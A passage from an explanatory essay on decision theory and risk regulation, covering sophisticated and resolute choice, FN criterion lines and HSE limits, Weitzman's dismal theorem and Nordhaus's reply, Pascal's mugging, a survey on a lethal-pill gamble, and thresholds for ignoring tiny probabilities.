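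One reply is that Clara should look ahead. If she knows she would exchange back, she won't pay for the first exchange. Decision theorists call this "sophisticated choice". It prevents the loss, but it also means that, before the draw, Clara would pay up to about $15,000 to have the later choice taken away, so that she can't act on free information.

The traveller with cyclical preferences can lose money even if she looks ahead. Suppose she can pay a penny to go to Cardiff now, or wait. If she waits, she can take Bangkok or wait again, and if she waits again she can choose between Cardiff and Amsterdam. She knows she would choose Amsterdam at the end, and she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, so she would take Bangkok at the second stage. Because she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she pays the penny, although she could have gone to Cardiff free by waiting twice. A defender who redescribes the outcomes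 can't easily use this argument for transitivity, because the redescription makes "Cardiff instead of Bangkok" and "Cardiff instead of Amsterdam" different prizes.

Clara could instead be resolute and take the million as planned. But she would be turning down an option that she rates almost twice as highly, because of tickets that can no longer win. In 1988 Peter Hammond proved that anyone who departs from expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or care about more than the consequences still ahead. Some defenders of such departures accept the second alternative. Once the mother's coin has picked Abbie, she has good reason not to toss it again, because the first toss made the result fair, even though she still has the same treat and the same two children in front of her. It is harder to see how the other 89 tickets give Clara a reason to take the million.

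Defenders of Buchak who rely on resolute choice also face the long-run argument, which uses the same rule. Wilkinson shows that sophisticated choice often leads to risk-neutral decisions too, at least early in a long series of choices, though less so near the end of life.

These arguments give Clara a reason to obey independence when she chooses. If they succeed, the equation again bears on choice, since every rational agent will prefer the prospect with the lower expected disutility. But a rule for consistent planning doesn't determine which of two prospects is riskier. Samuelson's bet has the same even chance of losing $100 whether Bob refuses it alone or accepts it as one of a hundred. The other 99 bets give him a reason to take that risk.

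## Rare disasters and expected harm

An agency can rely on averages for many small hazards, but not for an accident that might happen once in 100,000 years. For such accidents, which dam or factory the agency makes safer can depend on how it measures risk.

Sven Ove Hansson compares two hazards in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk. One has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person, and the other has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005. If all deaths are equally bad and their badness adds up, expected utility theory forbids preferring the single-death hazard. Hansson thinks preferring it is a common and morally reasonable form of caution.

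Preferring the single-death hazard is consistent with the equation, because disutility need not be proportional to the number of deaths. If the disutility of n deaths is n to the power 1.2, fifty deaths are about 109 times as bad as one, and the expected disutility is 0.001 for the single-death hazard and 0.00109 for the fifty-death hazard. Even a slightly convex curve is therefore enough to make the single-death hazard preferable.

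But suppose the same fifty people would face whichever hazard the agency leaves in place, and each is equally likely to be the single victim. Each then has a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying from the single-death hazard and a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from the hazard that would kill all fifty. The cautious choice, which leaves the single-death hazard in place, doubles everyone's chance of death. To justify it, the agency needs a reason why fifty deaths together are worse than fifty deaths apart, such as the loss of a whole community. The more steeply disutility rises with the number of deaths, the more separate deaths the agency would accept to prevent one large accident. If disutility is the square of the number of deaths, one accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 10,000 accidents that kill one person each.

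Hansson's other case is about fairness. Exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death gives 0.9 expected deaths, while exposing a hundred people to a 0.01 probability each gives 1. If all deaths count equally, the agency must put all the risk on one person. A convex disutility curve widens the gap. If the hundred risks are independent and disutility is the square of the number of deaths, the expected disutilities are 0.9 and 1.99. No convex curve can favour spreading the risk here, so a curve that reflects caution about large accidents can't also reflect this kind of fairness.

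Regulators usually protect individuals with a separate limit. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 framework of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets the highest tolerable yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below those limits, the regulator weighs costs against benefits.

### Limits on frequency and number

For large accidents, safety regulators often use a frequency-number curve, or FN curve. It shows how many accidents per year kill at least N people, for each value of N, and is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the damage. The regulator then draws a limit line that the curve should not cross. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general form

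F(N) ≤ C / N^α,

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths, C is the limit for one death, and α sets the steepness. When α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. When α is 2, it must be a hundred times as rare. The Dutch line for industrial installations uses an α of 2 and a C of 1 in 1,000. We can apply it to Hansson's hazards by treating his probabilities as yearly frequencies.

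| Hazard | Frequency | Limit if α = 1 | Limit if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fifty deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |

The fifty-death hazard meets the shallower limit easily but exceeds the steeper one 25 times over.

When a hazard can cause only one size of accident, a line with an α of 2 is equivalent to a cap on the expected square of the deaths. The two rules differ when accidents can vary in size, because the line limits each point of the curve separately, without adding them up. For example, a plant that has an accident every ten years, each killing 10 people, just meets the limit F(N) ≤ 1/N (an α of 1) and causes one death a year on average. A plant whose curve follows that limit from 1 to 100 deaths also just meets it, but causes about 5.2 deaths a year.

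In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) objected that criterion lines give such unreasonable results and are also inconsistent. In *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, Evans and Høj (2023) illustrate the inconsistency by adding a plant that kills 100 people once every hundred years. This plant also just meets the 1/N limit. If a regulator assesses the two single-size plants together and doubles the limit to 2/N, the combined curve reaches at most 55% of it. Both plants could then have accidents 80% more often and still pass.

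Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility instead. If each accident has its own disutility, the totals for separate plants add up correctly, even when the disutility curve is convex. The drawback is that two accidents in the same week count as no worse than two accidents ten years apart.

TU Delft also describes a proposed Dutch rule that would limit the sum of the expected number of deaths and three times the standard deviation. A 1% chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths have the same expectation, 0.01, but score about 0.31 and 3.01. Like variance, this rule can give a certain loss a lower score than a nearly certain one. A 90% chance of one death scores 1.8, while a certain death scores 1.

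Official practice is mixed on whether to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. *How safe is safe enough?* points out that the Dutch industrial rules do, while the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences count every death equally. In Britain, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that decisions about safety measures should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy not to enforce risk reductions on those grounds alone.

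According to TU Delft, steeper lines are meant to reflect public aversion to large accidents. The evidence for this aversion is weak. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) reviewed studies of attitudes to social risks and found more evidence against such aversion than for it. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) argues that people value each life less when many are in danger, which implies a curve that flattens as the death toll rises. But *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* (Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic) reports that people react more strongly to rare events that kill many at once than to frequent events that kill as many over time. A regulator who adopts a steep line therefore needs an argument for it beyond public opinion.

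### When expected disutility is infinite

A factory accident can kill only so many people, but the possible damage from climate change has no obvious limit. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that this lack of a limit can make the usual calculations break down. He measures welfare by consumption, after subtracting climate damage. Under one of the utility functions he considers plausible, disutility is 1 divided by consumption, so it doubles each time consumption halves.

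Suppose consumption is now 1 and disutility is 1 divided by consumption. There is a 1% chance that climate damage will halve consumption once, a 0.5% chance that it will halve it twice, and so on, with each further halving half as likely as the last. One halving adds 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 to expected disutility, two add 0.005 × 4 = 0.02, and every later possibility adds another 0.02. The total is infinite because disutility doubles with each halving, which offsets the lower probability. The expected loss of consumption is still below 2%, because the total chance of damage is 2% and no loss can exceed 100%. Expected shortfall in consumption is also finite because losses are capped.

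If each further halving were only a third as likely as the last, the total would be 0.06. The result depends on how quickly the probabilities fall, and Weitzman's "dismal theorem" gives a reason to expect them to fall slowly. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution. If we know its spread, extreme losses are so improbable that expected disutility is finite. But we have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it may be larger than our estimate. Accounting for this uncertainty gives a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. The probability of n halvings then falls roughly like a power of n, such as 1/n¹⁰. Disutility doubles with every halving, so it eventually grows faster than any power of n, and expected disutility is infinite. More data makes the probabilities fall faster, but no finite amount of data makes expected disutility finite.

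In Weitzman's theorem, the amount of present consumption people would give up for one sure unit in the future grows without limit. Expected disutility also grows without limit in this example, so it can no longer rank policies. A programme that made each of these disasters 90% less likely would leave expected disutility infinite, so the world's risk under the equation would be the same with or without the programme.

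Nordhaus (2010) replies in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, no matter how unlikely it is to hit the Earth. He would treat ruin as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also points out that the theorem includes no policies. If nothing we can do would prevent the very worst outcomes, they may not affect which policy is best.

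Nordhaus questions the heavy tails too. Weitzman had drawn on 22 studies to assume a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, figures he called "unbelievably crude". Nordhaus thinks Weitzman combined the studies wrongly, and uses ice-core records to argue for an upper bound of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. He also examined falls in output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He estimates that, with tails like the ones in that data, the theorem would require people to be about twice as risk-averse as Weitzman assumed.

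The historical data are less reassuring than they seem because they include no collapse of the whole world economy, and Weitzman argued that we can learn little from past observations about events more extreme than any so far. He had also anticipated the argument that physics limits how high temperatures can rise. Even if it does, he argued, we don't know how much damage extreme temperatures would do.

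Setting a limit on disutility removes the infinity. Weitzman sets one through a minimum level of consumption, but warns that the answer then depends on the limit. Suppose each further halving of consumption is 70% as likely as the last. If we stop counting after six halvings, expected disutility is 0.33. If we stop after nine, it is 0.98. The three extra possibilities have a combined probability of about 0.26% but account for two thirds of the larger total.

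A limit on disutility also makes people reckless about the largest disasters. If disutility stopped rising at a billion deaths, a certain loss of a billion lives would be worse than an even chance of human extinction. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) cites a finding by Buchholz and Schymura that catastrophes dominate the decision when utility has no lower limit and play no role when it has one.

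Enormous gains cause the same problem. In the thought experiment "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, so he offers a reward worth two trillion wallets. If utility has no upper limit, he can always promise enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected utility. Counting only harms as risk avoids the problem when the stranger promises a reward, but not when he threatens an equally enormous harm.

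### The pill survey

If death had infinite disutility, no avoidable chance of it would be acceptable, however small. Some people seem to reason this way. In a February 1998 survey, Chanel and Chichilnisky asked members of a French research centre in quantitative economics to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who swallowed one and survived would receive a million francs (about $169,000 at the exchange rate given in the paper, although the paper says $220,000).

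Of the 64 people who answered, 33 refused. In 2009, 120 people were asked the same question, including 57 of the original group, and 77 refused. Fifteen of the 57 had changed their answer, 12 of them from yes to no. Nine of the 15 had had children in the meantime. A new parent of twins wrote of being fully happy and wanting nothing more.

If utility rises in a straight line with money, anyone who refuses must value their life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's output in 1998. Studies of the risks people accept in jobs and other markets usually value a life at between $1.7 million and $7 million. Most of the respondents had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics, so Chanel and Chichilnisky doubt that they misunderstood the odds. They suggest that those who refused focused on the frightening outcome and ignored its probability.

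In *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018) tried to show that risk aversion can't explain these refusals, but their results support a weaker conclusion. They treat life as an amount of wealth, and find that someone with an exponential utility function and a life worth $7 million could reasonably refuse the pill. But this person would also refuse $10 for a one in 10 trillion chance of death, and so could hardly justify crossing a street to pick up a banknote. TU Delft's figures for Dutch traffic imply an average risk of death of about one in a billion for every 15 minutes of the day and night. One respondent switched from no to yes after noticing that everyday life involved much bigger risks for less reward.

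Blasco and Chichilnisky also say that some respondents would refuse at any odds. That is inconsistent with expected utility if death is only finitely bad, since a small enough chance of death would then be worth taking for the money. But the survey question gave only one probability, so a refusal doesn't show whether the person would also refuse a smaller chance of death.

Chichilnisky's alternative drops the continuity axiom and adds a second term to expected utility that responds only to extreme events. In simple cases, the rule resembles a weighted average of a prospect's expected utility and its worst outcome. If a life is worth $3 million and the prize is $220,000, anyone who gives the worst outcome more than about 7% of the weight will refuse the pill at any odds. The rule also fits everyday risks poorly. Someone who would ever risk death for $10 can give the worst outcome at most 1/300,000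 of the weight, and so should take the pill. People who refuse it may therefore be reacting to a vivid description of death more than showing a consistent attitude to risk.

HSE's framework nonetheless allows a similar refusal. HSE says that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another proposal is to treat any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, as zero. Someone following this rule would take the pill, refuse the mugger and ignore the least likely asteroids. The rule also makes the infinite total finite. In the example where each halving of consumption is half as likely as the last, only the first 14 possibilities are above the threshold, and expected disutility is 0.28. Lowering the threshold to one in a billion includes 24 possibilities and raises the total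 to 0.48, so the choice of threshold still needs justification.

The result of applying a threshold also depends on how an analyst divides up the possibilities. A reactor with 10,000 separate ways to fail, each with a yearly probability just under one in a million, has almost a 1% chance of failing each year. An analyst who applied the threshold to each way separately would report no risk.

Expected harm also depends on how many people are exposed. In TU Delft's example, a technical fault gives each car a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a death. A driver might sensibly ignore that risk, but across 10 million cars the fault would cause about 100 deaths a year.

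Weitzman also objects to the common practice of dismissing the probabilities of extreme warming as too speculative to use. In his model, the less we know about those probabilities, the more they add to expected disutility, so leaving them out removes the part of the calculation that matters most.

Nordhaus describes a more careful way to decide which rare events to leave out. Suppose planners want to know how far from a geological fault to allow building. They first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and find that 100 metres is enough. They then repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance levels off, they can ignore the remaining earthquakes, because including them would not change the decision. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, they cannot justify any particular cut-off this way. Nordhaus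 concludes that nobody has yet shown that climate change is a case of the second kind, though he thinks analysts should keep checking for such cases.
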